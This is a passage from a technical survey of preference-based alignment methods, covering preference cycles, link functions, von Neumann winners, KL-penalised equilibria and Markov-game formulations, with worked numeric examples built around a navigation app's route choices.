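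The number of cycles can also be a misleading measure of how far preferences are from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues describe two sets of preferences over 102 items, one with a single cycle and the other with 100, although reversing one pair would turn either set into a perfect ranking.

I think the group argument shows that a group of reasonable raters can produce preference cycles, but it doesn't show that cycles are common. The Bradley-Terry reward and the embedding model nearly tie on RewardBench 2, which is only weak evidence that cycles matter little in ordinary data, since most pairs in that benchmark may have a clear winner.

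### Goals that no reward expresses

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) shows that some goals cannot be expressed by a reward function even though they are transitive, so cycles are not the only reason a reward can fail.

The *Direct Preference Process* framework consists of observations, actions, a fixed number of steps, and an environment in which the next observation may depend on the whole history. Instead of a reward, it has a relation that compares probability distributions over trajectories. A policy is optimal if, from every history that can occur, it leads to a distribution at least as good as any other policy's.

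Four conditions on the relation matter here. A, B and C stand for distributions over trajectories:

- **Total preorder:** the relation covers every pair of distributions, and it is transitive.
- **Consistency:** if B is at least as good as A, this remains true after mixing both with C in the same proportions.
- **Convexity:** consistency also holds in reverse, so if the mixture with B is at least as good as the mixture with A, then B is at least as good as A.
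- **Interpolation:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a reward can express a preference relation if and only if the relation is a total preorder that satisfies convexity and interpolation. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a weaker condition guarantees an optimal policy. If the relation is a total preorder that satisfies consistency, there is always an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. A policy is optimal if no change to a single action, at any history, would lead to something better.

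This result would not hold without consistency. Colaço Carr and colleagues construct a goal for which the best policy, judged from the start, uses a certain action as little as possible, but the best policy after one particular first step uses it as much as possible. The preference relation is a total preorder, but no policy is optimal both at the start and after that step.

One example of a goal without a reward is a tie-breaking rule. Suppose a navigation app should make arrival at the harbour as likely as possible, and should consider the scenery only when two options are equally likely to succeed. Failing to arrive is worst, a plain journey is better, and a scenic journey is best. Interpolation requires some gamble between failure and a scenic journey to be exactly as good as a guaranteed plain journey. But any chance of failure makes the gamble worse than the plain journey, and with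 no chance of failure the gamble is a guaranteed scenic journey, which is better. No reward can therefore express this goal, although the best policy is easy to describe.

A developer could object that she only needs the right policy, and a reward can give her that without matching the whole preference relation. She could give 100 points for arriving and 1 for scenery. A policy that maximizes this reward takes the wrong route only if the scenic one adds less than about a 1% chance of failure, and in that case she can raise the 100. In any finite environment, a large enough weight gives the right policies. But the weight depends on the environment, so one that works in one city may fail in another.

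The Direct Preference Process shows that rewards have limits, but there are problems with using it to argue for the general preference model. The theorem requires transitivity, so it doesn't apply to the three-route example. The pairwise payoff can't express the tie-breaking goal either, because a win rate is an average and averages always satisfy interpolation. Suppose every rater prefers any arrival to a failure, and a scenic arrival to a plain one. A policy that takes a scenic route and fails 40% of the time will then beat one that always arrives by a plain route in 60% of comparisons. The 100-to-1 reward comes much closer to what the raters want, so the general preference model is worse for goals like this one.

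### When comparisons don't reveal the reward

Suppose people do have a reward in mind. To recover it from how often they choose each option, a developer has to know the *link function*, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, it is the logistic function. A different link would give different rewards for the same choices. When actions have random results, the best action can depend on how far apart the rewards are as well as on their order. So without the right link, even unlimited comparisons may not identify the best policy.

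Two lemmas in Wang and colleagues prove this. The first, Lemma 2, covers an unknown link. There are three outcomes, which we can call good, middling and bad. People prefer good to middling 70% of the time, middling to bad 80%, and good to bad 90.3%. Action b always leads to the middling outcome. Action a leads to the good outcome with probability 0.61 and to the bad one with probability 0.39. (The printed proof has these two probabilities the wrong way round, and with them that way round b is better under both links.)

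The logistic link fits the three percentages exactly. So does a link where the probability is 0.5 plus the reward gap for gaps up to 0.3, and rises about half as fast after that.

| | Logistic link | Other link |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of good outcome | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Reward of middling outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of bad outcome | −1.386 | −0.3 |
| Expected reward of a | −0.024 | 0.005 |
| Expected reward of b | 0 | 0 |
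| Better action | b | a |

Asking more people to compare the same outcomes won't help, because both links already fit perfectly.

Lemma 3 covers the case where the link function is known but too flat. Suppose people always choose the outcome with the higher reward, however small the difference. Their choices then reveal only the order of the outcomes, because the size of a gap can be inferred only from how often people choose the worse option, and these people never choose it. Three outcomes could have rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1, or of 1, 0 and −0.5. Suppose one action always gives the middle outcome, and action a gives the best or the worst with equal probability. The expected reward of a is −0.25 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so a is the worse action in the first case and the better one in the second.

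The general preference model needs no link function. In the Lemma 2 case, a beats b with probability 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 50.5%, so a is the better action by win rate. But if the logistic link is the true one, people's expected reward is higher under b, and choosing by win rate gives the wrong action. The model avoids the question of which reward is right by comparing actions on win rate instead, and a developer who cares about expected reward should not count that as an advantage.

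The size of reward gaps still matters for language models, even though many of their tasks aren't random in this way. When a model writes a single answer, it controls every token, so pure reward maximisation requires only the order of the rewards. But RLHF also penalises drift from the reference policy, and the balance between reward and penalty depends on the size of the gaps. A wrong link function therefore changes how far training moves the policy, even if it leaves the ranking of answers intact.

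Some evidence suggests that wrong assumptions about how people choose can be fairly harmless. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that if people compare behaviour by regret but the developer assumes they compare it by summed reward, the fitted function approximates the *optimal advantage*. This measures how much an action lowers the expected total reward compared with acting optimally. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and all other actions have a negative advantage, so using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

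Errors in the fitted version can change the best policy if the highest value in some state isn't zero. For example, a policy may gain by repeating a loop whose total is positive. Knox and colleagues find that the mistake does little damage once a developer deals with this problem. But their analysis uses a logistic link throughout, and only its input is wrong, so the result doesn't address Lemma 2.

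### The case for keeping a reward

If a reward exists and the link is known, comparisons are almost as useful as rewards. Wang and colleagues prove this with a *preference-to-reward interface*, which sits between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the human raters. The developer starts with a set of candidate reward functions that contains the true one. The interface then works as follows:

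1. A random policy produces one trajectory, τ₀, which serves as a fixed point of comparison.
2. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface checks whether the remaining candidates nearly agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they do, it returns that number without any human input.
3. If they don't, raters compare τ with τ₀ several times, and the interface converts the percentage into a reward difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 80% in favour of τ becomes 1.39.
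4. The interface then discards the candidates that fit the answers so far too poorly.

Measuring every reward relative to τ₀ subtracts the same constant everywhere, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The learning algorithm has to tolerate small errors in its rewards, but many existing ones do. It then needs exactly as many runs in the environment as it would with real rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on how complicated the reward is, and not on how long the algorithm trains. For a small MDP with |S| states, |A| actions and H steps, where people compare single state-action pairs, a policy within ε of the best needs on the order of

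H²|S|²|A|² / (α²ε²)

comparisons, leaving out logarithmic factors.

Here α is the smallest slope of the link over the possible reward gaps. With a logistic link and gaps of at most 1, α is about 0.2 and 1/α² is about 26. With gaps of up to 10, as can happen when people compare whole trajectories, 1/α² is close to 500 million. The reason is the same as for Lemma 3. If nearly 100% of people prefer τ to τ₀, a tiny change in that percentage corresponds to a large change in the reward, so measuring the reward takes a great many answers. The "almost as useful" claim therefore holds when people are often unsure which option is better.

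A reward also makes better use of noisy answers. Suppose ten replies are about equally good and ten people compare each pair. An unrestricted preference table estimates each pair's percentage from that pair's ten answers, with a standard error of about 16 points. A Bradley-Terry reward uses all 450 answers together, because comparing x with z also gives information about x against y. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, this reduces the standard error to about 7 points. The unrestricted table would also contain many cycles caused only by noise, and a policy trained on it would respond to them. A reward averages out these cycles, but it would average out real ones too. Low-rank preference models are a compromise between a reward and an unrestricted table.

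The third advantage of a reward function is that it scores each output on its own, so a developer can use it to filter training data, pick the best of 100 answers with 100 evaluations, or check whether quality has dropped since last month. A preference model can only judge an output relative to another, and if preferences cycle, the result may depend on which other output it is compared with.

A common complaint about reward functions is that a policy trained against a fitted reward will learn behaviour that the reward overrates. The same problem can occur with a general preference model, which is also a fitted network (or a language model acting as a judge), even though it takes two responses as input. If it wrongly prefers long answers, the policy that wins the comparison game will write long answers. An adaptive opponent doesn't help, because the same faulty model determines both players'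 payoffs. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* lists the need for an accurate and representative preference function as a main limitation of both its own method and Nash learning.

Bias in a preference judge can be large enough to change conclusions. AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares replies, has a corrected score because GPT-4 favours longer ones. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* reports that a Tülu 3 model trained with DPO has a raw win rate of 40%, ahead of Gemma 2 9B with 37%. After the correction for length, Gemma has 48% and the Tülu model 33%. A developer who used the uncorrected judge as a preference model would be rewarding length, even without an explicit reward function.

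## What counts as the best policy without a reward

The general preference model has no reward to maximise, so the best policy must be defined another way. Most work on this model uses a definition from game theory, the von Neumann winner.

### The von Neumann winner

A von Neumann winner is a policy π* that no rival beats more than half the time:

M[π*, π] ≥ 1/2 for every policy π

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) gives a short proof that a von Neumann winner, which may be a randomised policy, always exists. The game between two policies has a value of one half, so by the minimax theorem each player has a strategy that wins with probability at least one half against any opposing policy. Such a strategy is by definition a von Neumann winner. The proof doesn't require preferences to be transitive.

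Both players can use the same policy, π*. If the second player runs π*, the first wins at most half the time, because the two payoffs sum to one. When both run π*, neither gains by switching, so (π*, π*) is a Nash equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues prove that such a symmetric equilibrium exists, and Wang and colleagues use it to define the von Neumann winner.

The *exploitability* of a policy is the best rival's win rate against it, minus one half. If the best rival wins 60% of the time, the exploitability is 0.1. A von Neumann winner has exploitability zero. Wang et al. and Dudík et al. use a scale twice as large, so their "ε-approximate" winner has an exploitability of at most ε/2 by the definition here.

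Whether a policy is a von Neumann winner also depends on which policies it is compared with. Dudík and colleagues consider a search engine that sees a query before it acts. They let the learner choose from a fixed class of policies, such as decision trees, and they average the win rate over queries. The winner within a small class may do badly on some queries and make up for it on others. This can't happen if the class contains every possible policy, because another policy could do better on the weak queries and copy the winner on the rest.

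### Solving the three-route example

On the scale from −1 to 1, X beats Y by 0.6, Y beats Z by 0.4 and Z beats X by 0.2. Suppose the navigation app shows the three routes with probabilities x, y and z. A rival that always takes X gains 0.6 whenever the app shows Y and loses 0.2 whenever it shows Z. This rival breaks even when

0.6y = 0.2z, so z = 3y

A rival that always takes Y gains 0.4 against Z and loses 0.6 against X, so it breaks even when

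0.4z = 0.6x, so z = 1.5x

The probabilities must sum to one, which gives X 1/3, Y 1/6 and Z 1/2. The win rates of this mixture, from the original table, are:

- against X: 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.5
- against Y: 1/3 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.5
- against Z: 1/3 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.5

Every rival policy produces some mixture of these routes, so no rival can win more than half the time. To follow this strategy, the app chooses a and b equally often, and after a it chooses c two times out of three.

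Each route's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. Z gets the largest share because X beats Y by the widest margin. Y is included despite its poor record because without it, the app would always choose Z over X, and a rival could then win 70% of the time by playing Y.

The Bradley-Terry reward fitted to this example earlier gives a different policy. It ranks X first, because X has 1.2 total wins and Y and Z have 0.9 each. A policy that maximises this reward always takes X, so it loses to Z 60% of the time and has an exploitability of 0.1. X is still the safest single route, because always taking Z loses to Y 70% of the time and always taking Y loses to X 80% of the time.

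### From voting theory to machine learning

The von Neumann winner comes from voting theory, where the options are candidates and M[x, y] is the share of voters who prefer x to y. Voting theorists call it a *maximal lottery*. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) trace its history in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. Germain Kreweras first considered the idea in 1965. Peter Fishburn independently proposed it in 1984 and studied it in more detail. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists later rediscovered it or variants of it.

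Kreweras used a slightly different payoff that counts only which option the majority prefers, so a 51% win is worth as much as a 99% win. In the three-route example, each route then beats one rival and loses to the other by equal amounts, so the solution chooses each route with probability one third. With the real percentages, X beats that mixture about 57% of the time. Fishburn's version covers both payoffs.

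Dudík and colleagues introduced the term "von Neumann winner" in their work on duelling bandits. Most earlier work in that field had assumed that one option beats each of the others. Dudík and colleagues doubted that this would hold for large sets of policies, because a population's preferences can cycle.

### Condorcet, Copeland and Borda winners

Voting theory has several other definitions of "best", and they can disagree:

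| Winner | Definition | Three-route example |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Beats every other option | None |
| Copeland | Beats the largest number of other options | Three-way tie, one win each |
| Borda | Has the highest average win rate when all rivals are equally common | X |
| von Neumann | Loses to no option more than half the time, and may be random | X 1/3, Y 1/6, Z 1/2 |

Dudík and colleagues note that if there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the only von Neumann winner. The von Neumann winner therefore extends the idea of a Condorcet winner to cases where preferences cycle.

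Swamy and colleagues claim that fitting a reward is akin to finding a Copeland winner. They describe this winner as the option that beats the most others, but their formula adds up the preferences themselves, so a 90% win counts for more than a 55% win. The formula therefore computes a Borda score. The two definitions give the same result in their example because it contains only certain wins, certain losses and even splits.

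The difference matters when preferences are less extreme. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the Condorcet and Copeland winner. But B's win rates sum to 1.35 and A's to 1.10, so with equal numbers of comparisons the Bradley-Terry fit gives B the highest reward. A policy that maximises this reward picks B, which loses to A 55% of the time. Maximising a fitted reward can therefore lead to the wrong option even when preferences are transitive, and is better described as a Borda method.

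*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* supports this description by showing that the reward closest to a table of pairwise scores, in the least-squares sense, is each reply's average score against replies from the reference policy. This average is a Borda score that weights each opposing reply by its probability under the reference policy.

Borda and Copeland winners also change when someone adds copies of an option. If the app lists Z twice, Y beats both copies and becomes the Copeland winner. If it lists Z three times, Y also becomes the Borda winner, with a total of 2.3 against 2.0 for X, although X still beats Y 80% of the time. The von Neumann winner stays the same, except that Z's probability of one half is divided among the copies. Dudík and colleagues consider this important because a class of policies may contain many that behave identically. A language model can likewise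 word the same answer in many ways.

### Does it match the reward-optimal policy when a reward exists?

Swamy and colleagues say that when a reward explains people's preferences, the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy for that reward. Wang and colleagues make the same claim only for deterministic transitions.

The following gamble shows that the condition is necessary. One action always gives a return of 1. The other gives 10 with probability 20% and otherwise 0, so its expected return is 2. People compare outcomes by the Bradley-Terry model with these returns as rewards. When the gamble pays 10, they almost always prefer it. When it pays 0, they still prefer it about 27% of the time, because the model allows for noisy choices. The gamble's win rate is therefore

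0.2 × σ(9) + 0.8 × σ(−1) ≈ 0.2 × 0.9999 + 0.8 × 0.269 ≈ 0.415

The reward-optimal policy always gambles because the gamble has twice the expected return, but the von Neumann winner never does because the gamble wins only 41.5% of comparisons. Swamy and colleagues' claim is too broad because their set-up allows random transitions.

When transitions are deterministic, a policy can choose the trajectory with the highest reward, which wins at least half the time against any other, but when transitions are random, it can choose only a distribution over trajectories. The probability of winning can't exceed 1, so against a return of 1, a return of 10 is only slightly more likely to win than a return of 5. If every return in the example were ten times smaller, the gamble would win about 52% of the time, because the logistic function is nearly a straight line for small reward gaps.

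The claim holds for a language model that writes a single reply, because the model controls every token. It can fail in robotics and in conversations, where the user's answers are partly random. In those cases, a developer who trusts the reward should maximise it. The von Neumann winner makes sense if the goal is for people to prefer the result as often as possible.

### The case from social choice theory

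Brandl and colleagues give a different argument for the von Neumann winner, based on what a fair voting rule should do. Their rules take a population's rankings and return an option or a lottery over options. They study two requirements:

- **Population-consistency:** if two separate groups of people would both choose the same lottery, the combined group should choose it too.
- **Composition-consistency:** adding variants of an option should not change the probability of any other option. The variants should divide the original option's probability in the proportions they would get if they were the only options.

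Population-consistency is easy to check for the von Neumann winner. If a lottery wins at least half the time against every rival in both groups, it also does so in the combined group, because its win rate there against each rival is an average of its win rates in the two groups. Swamy and colleagues point out that this property is useful when developers merge preference datasets.

To illustrate composition-consistency, suppose the app splits Z into two versions that run along opposite sides of the same street. Both versions do equally well against X and equally well against Y, and 60% of people prefer the first version to the second. The von Neumann winner still gives X a third and Y a sixth. The first version of Z gets the remaining half, because it would beat the second if they were the only two options.

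Brandl and colleagues prove that no rule can meet both requirements without randomisation, and that with randomisation, only the rule that returns the maximal lotteries does. The proof also assumes some technical conditions, such as that small changes in the population don't cause arbitrary jumps and that ties are rare. A follow-up, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026), extends the result from fractions of a population to finite numbers of voters and shows that the exact result needs an unlimited supply of possible options. With a finite supply of at least five, some other rules also meet both requirements, but any lottery they choose is approximately maximal.

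The theorem also helps explain why the payoff should be the preference probability itself. Other payoffs give different equilibria in the three-route example:

| Payoff | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Log-odds | 32% | 15% | 53% |
| Preference probability | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| Cube of the margin | 22% | 3% | 75% |

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the exact conditions under which a transformed payoff still selects a Condorcet winner. It also gives them for *Smith consistency*, which means never choosing an option outside the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Many payoffs meet both conditions, so the exact payoff matters little if these are the developer's only goals. Population-consistency is stricter, and the cube of the margin fails it when there are at least four options.

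The preference probability does guarantee Smith consistency. Suppose a policy sometimes chose an option outside the group. A rival playing the von Neumann winner of the options inside the group would at least tie when the policy chose from inside the group and win more than half the time when the policy chose from outside, so the policy would lose overall. This argument depends on the two payoffs summing to one. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* warns that several preference models in current use don't guarantee the symmetry that Smith consistency needs.

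The social choice argument is also limited. Its rules use only people's rankings, so it cannot settle cases like the gamble, where the sizes of the rewards matter.

### Objections to the von Neumann winner

The most obvious objection to the von Neumann winner is that it can ignore a large minority. If 51% of people prefer reply A to reply B, it always gives A, and the other 49% never get the reply they want. Swamy and colleagues make a similar complaint about reward models. When people are evenly split, a small error in the fitted reward can make the policy give one reply almost every time. But the von Neumann winner, their own solution, has the same weakness. At an exact tie, always giving A is as much a von Neumann winner as mixing the two replies, and a small error in the preference function is enough to make one reply the only winner.

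An alternative is *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite. In the example, A would appear 51% of the time and B 49%. Brandl and colleagues note that this method meets population-consistency but fails composition-consistency. It also pleases fewer people. If 80% prefer A, always giving A pleases 80% of people, while random dictatorship's 80-20 mixture pleases 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. One advantage over the von Neumann winner is that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

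With three replies, a larger group's favourite can even appear less often than a smaller group's. Suppose 40% of a population rank the replies A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. By the formula in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, the von Neumann winner gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. As in the three-route example, each reply's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets more than B because A beats B by 65 to 35, while C beats A by only 60 to 40.

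Some developers want *preference matching*, in which the model produces replies in proportion to people's preferences. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* proves that a game cannot achieve this exactly if its payoff is a smooth transformation of the preference probabilities, so these developers must change something other than the payoff.

A win rate also ignores how strongly people feel, which is a serious problem. If 60% slightly prefer A and 40% find A offensive, A still wins. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to the same comparisons has the same problem, because a 60-40 split gives a reward gap of about 0.41 whether the minority is mildly disappointed or deeply upset. A developer would have to measure strength of feeling separately, for example by asking people to rate harm.

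Horwitz and colleagues propose a partial remedy. They replace the average of a reply's win rates over opponents with a risk measure, which gives extra weight to the opponents against which the reply does worst. The same method can favor the groups of raters who like a reply least. The researchers prove that, with a KL penalty, the two players can still share one equilibrium policy. But the method can protect a minority only if the data show which raters belong to it.

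A third group of objections concerns randomness. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* argues that a random policy may be undesirable when consistency and reliability are critical. Someone who asks the same medical question twice might reasonably expect the same answer.

Brandl and colleagues reply that whether a lottery is acceptable depends on the decision. They accept that a random result would be highly controversial in a presidential election, but think it could suit coworkers choosing where to eat lunch every day. A chatbot is like the lunch group because it answers similar questions many times, but an individual user may ask an important question only once.

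Apart from exact ties, the von Neumann winner randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which this winner gave positive probability to fewer than four on average, and evidence that most political elections have a Condorcet winner. But language models produce many more candidate replies than an election has candidates, and in simulations with 15 voters the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three options to 59% with 50.

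### What the KL penalty changes

In practice, developers usually add the same penalty as in RLHF, which keeps each player close to the reference policy. Horwitz and colleagues give the condition for the resulting equilibrium:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(M[y, π] / β)

Here M[y, π] is the probability that reply y beats a reply from the equilibrium policy, and β is the strength of the penalty. The equilibrium policy appears on both sides of the equation, so we have to solve for it. There is always exactly one solution, even when the game without the penalty has several equilibria.

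This equilibrium is generally not a von Neumann winner. In the three-route example, if the reference policy takes each route a third of the time, the solutions are:

| β | X | Y | Z | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6% | 32.0% | 32.4% | 56.4% |
| 0.1 | 43.7% | 19.6% | 36.6% | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 35.2% | 16.1% | 48.7% | 50.3% |
| No penalty | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

With a strong penalty, the policy stays close to the reference policy, so a route's share depends mainly on how well that route does against the reference policy. X has the highest average win rate, so it is the most common route, as it would be with a fitted reward. As the penalty weakens, the policy has to do well against itself, and Z overtakes X.

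The penalty also reduces the majority problem. Suppose 51% of people prefer reply A to reply B, and the reference policy gives each reply half the time. The equilibrium gives A 52.5% of the time at β = 0.1 and 73% of the time at β = 0.01. A developer could choose β so that the proportions match people's preferences, but the right value depends on the pair, and is 0.25 for a 51-49 split and about 0.22 for an 80-20 split.

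*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* shows that if the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry reward and the payoff is the log-odds instead of the probability, the penalised equilibrium is exactly the RLHF policy for that reward. With probabilities as the payoff, the two policies can differ even when such a reward exists.

### Stackelberg learning and Markov chains

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* changes the order of play so that a Leader replies first and a Follower, who sees that reply, tries to give a better one. The Leader therefore looks for the reply that does best against the strongest response to it. Without a KL penalty, the Leader never needs to randomise, because the Follower sees the actual reply.

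In the three-route example, X wins 40% of the time against its strongest response, Z wins 30% and Y wins 20%. The Leader therefore takes X, and the Follower responds with Z, which beats X 60% of the time. A user who sees only the first suggestion gets X, the same result as with the fitted reward. The Leader's choice is the least exploitable only among policies that don't randomise.

This method has an advantage when users can ask for another reply. Suppose people divide equally among the three rankings of Condorcet's paradox, so that the von Neumann winner gives each reply a third of the time. A user who draws two independent replies from it sees their favourite with probability 56%, and one who draws three sees it with probability 70%. The Follower instead goes from each reply to the one that beats it. If the Leader chooses the first reply at random, the user sees their favourite with probability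 67% after two replies and 100% after three.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* also makes each new reply depend on the last. Starting from reply x, it draws the next reply y with probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(U(x, y))

where U(x, y) is larger when people are more likely to prefer y to x. Repeating this step many times produces stable long-run proportions, and the method uses these as its policy. The paper criticises the Nash approach as too pessimistic, because it prepares for the worst possible opponent, and a language model may never face one.

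The long-run proportions don't have the von Neumann winner's guarantee. In the three-route example, with equal reference probabilities and log-odds as U, the chain settles at about 40% X, 28% Y and 32% Z. A rival that always takes X beats this policy 55% of the time. When a Bradley-Terry reward nearly fits the preferences, the chain's long-run proportions are nearly the same as the KL-penalised equilibrium, so the choice between them matters mainly when cycles are strong.

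## Writing the comparison of two policies as a Markov game

The three-route example has only three trajectories, so a few lines of algebra were enough to find its von Neumann winner. A process with ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion possible action sequences, too many to list in a preference table. Reinforcement learning avoids such tables by working out one decision at a time, and Markov games extend this approach to two decision-makers. Wang and colleagues showed that comparing two policies is a Markov game with an unusual limit on what each player knows.

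### Markov games

A Markov game is a Markov decision process with more than one player. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the idea under the name in his title. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, applied it to learning systems. With two players whose payoffs always add up to the same total, each step works as follows:

1. Both players observe the shared state s.
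2. They choose actions a and b at the same moment, so neither sees the other's choice first.
3. The first player receives a payoff r(s, a, b) and the second receives the rest of the total.
4. The transition rule draws the next state, with probabilities that depend on s, a and b.

Littman points out that this covers two familiar problems. If the opponent has only one action, the game is an ordinary Markov decision process with a reward. If there is only one state, the game is a single table of payoffs, like the penalty kick.

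When the game lasts a fixed number of steps H, the players can solve it by working backwards from the last one. Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the equations:

Q_h(s, a, b) = r_h(s, a, b) + expected V_{h+1}(next state)

V_h(s) = max over p of min over q of the average of Q_h(s, a, b)

Here p and q are the players' probabilities for their actions in state s, and V is zero after the last step. At the last step, each state is a small constant-sum game, and the minimax theorem gives its value. At the step before, adding these values to the immediate payoffs again gives one small game per state. If each player has ten actions, each small game has 100 entries, however long the whole game lasts.

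Littman's games have no fixed last step. He multiplies later payoffs by a discount factor, which can also be read as the probability that the game continues. He applies similar equations repeatedly until the values settle. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Shapley with the first proof that two-player zero-sum games of this kind have an equilibrium in stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state.

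Littman tested the method on a simplified game of soccer on a 4-by-5 grid, where a defender who stands in the right square takes the ball. He trained one policy with minimax values and another with ordinary Q-learning, which has no separate term for the opponent's action. Each policy learned by playing against another learner of the same type. The Q-learning policy won 99.5% of its completed games against a random opponent and 76.3% against a hand-built one, while the minimax policy won 99.3% and 53.7%. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax policy won 37.5% of the games against its challenger, short of the 50% that a fully trained minimax policy would reach. The Q-learning policy won none, because it never randomised and a defender can always block a predictable attack.

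### Two copies of one process

To turn a comparison of policies into a Markov game, Wang and colleagues take two copies of the reward-free MDP and give one to each player. The state of the game is the pair (s, s′), where s is the first player's position in the first copy and s′ is the second player's position in the second. Each copy moves on its own:

P(next s, next s′ | s, s′, a, a′) = P(next s | s, a) · P(next s′ | s′, a′)

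They call such games *factorised and independent*. Neither player can affect what happens in the other's copy, whereas in Littman's soccer game one player can block the other's path. The players are connected only through the payoff, which comes after both trajectories, τ and τ′, are complete. The first player receives M[τ, τ′] and the second receives the rest.

Because the copies are independent, they can differ by chance. Suppose both players run a travel assistant that asks how the visitor is travelling, and she answers "walking" 70% of the time and "driving" otherwise. In 42% of pairs, she will give different answers in the two copies, so the rater will compare conversations that differ partly by chance.

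Wang and colleagues let each player choose actions using only the states and actions so far in its own copy. A *restricted Nash equilibrium* is a pair of such policies, μ* for the first player and ν* for the second, where neither player can gain by switching to another such policy. They show that both μ* and ν* are von Neumann winners in the original problem (Proposition 10 in the conference version, 11 in the preprint).

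They treat the result as immediate from the definitions, but it is worth going through the steps. The probability of a pair of trajectories is a product with one factor for each action and each transition. Every factor involves only one copy, so we can sort the factors into two groups:

P(τ, τ′) = P(τ under μ) · P(τ′ under ν)

The first player's expected payoff is therefore M[μ, ν], the win rate of μ against ν. The rest follows from symmetry:

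- The first player cannot gain by switching from μ* to ν*, so M[μ*, ν*] is at least M[ν*, ν*], which is one half.
- The second player cannot gain by switching from ν* to μ*, so M[μ*, ν*] is at most M[μ*, μ*], which is also one half.
- M[μ*, ν*] is therefore exactly one half. Since no rival can push the first player below this, μ* wins at least half the time against every policy. The same reasoning with the players swapped covers ν*.

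The argument also works when an algorithm finds only an approximate equilibrium. If neither player can gain more than δ by switching, the same steps show that each policy has an exploitability of at most 2δ.

### The hidden rival

The comparison game is *partially observable*, meaning that each player sees only part of the game's state. In soccer or chess, both players can see the whole game. But when someone uses a navigation app, no rival policy is running. The rival exists only in the definition of the win rate, as another policy that might have served the same person, so the app's policy must work without knowing the rival's state.

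The three-route example shows what goes wrong if a developer ignores this and solves the comparison game as an ordinary Markov game. After the first step there are four possible pairs of states. If each player could see both, the last step would look like this:

| Player is in | Rival is in | Player chooses | Rival chooses | Player wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | u | c | c | 50% |
| u | v | d | e | 70% |
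| v | u | e | d | 30% |
| v | v | e | e | 50% |

We then work back to the first step, where action a wins 50% of the time against a rival that chooses a and 70% against one that chooses b. Action b wins only 30% and 50% against the same two rivals, so both players choose a. The solution is to play a first, then c if the rival is in u and d if the rival is in v.

Since both players choose a, they both arrive in u and then choose c, which gives route X. The instruction to choose d against a rival in v is never used, and the deployed app could not follow it anyway. If the developer deploys the behaviour that the solution produces, everyone gets X. A rival that always takes Z then beats the app 60% of the time. The calculation gave the app a 70% chance of winning against such a rival, but only because it assumed the app would see the rival in v and switch to Y.

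Working backwards inside a single copy also fails. In u, people prefer X to Y, so the developer chooses c. The choice at the start is then between X and Z, and people prefer Z. The app therefore always takes Z, which loses to Y 70% of the time. This method discards Y because it compares Y only with X in u, but Y beats Z, a route that never passes through u.

Lang and colleagues deal with this by defining a value function that measures how well a policy does from the current state onwards against a rival that always starts from the beginning. They acknowledge that this might seem odd, and explain that the best choice in a state should hold up against every rival policy, including those that never reach that state.

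With the rival hidden, the right choice in u depends on how often the rival goes there. Action c does 30 percentage points better than d against X and against Y, and 30 points worse against Z. So c is better when the rival chooses a more than half the time, and d is better when the rival chooses a less than half the time. The first step depends on the second in turn. If both players follow a with c a fraction k of the time, then a beats b with probability

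0.4k + 0.7(1 − k) = 0.7 − 0.3k

which is above one half only when k is below two thirds.

Neither decision can therefore be settled before the other. If the rival always chooses a, the best reply in u is c. If everyone in u chooses c, b is the better first move. Once everyone chooses b, d is the better choice in u, and then a is better again. This cycle stops only when the rival chooses a exactly half the time and follows it with c two thirds of the time, which is the von Neumann winner from the previous section.

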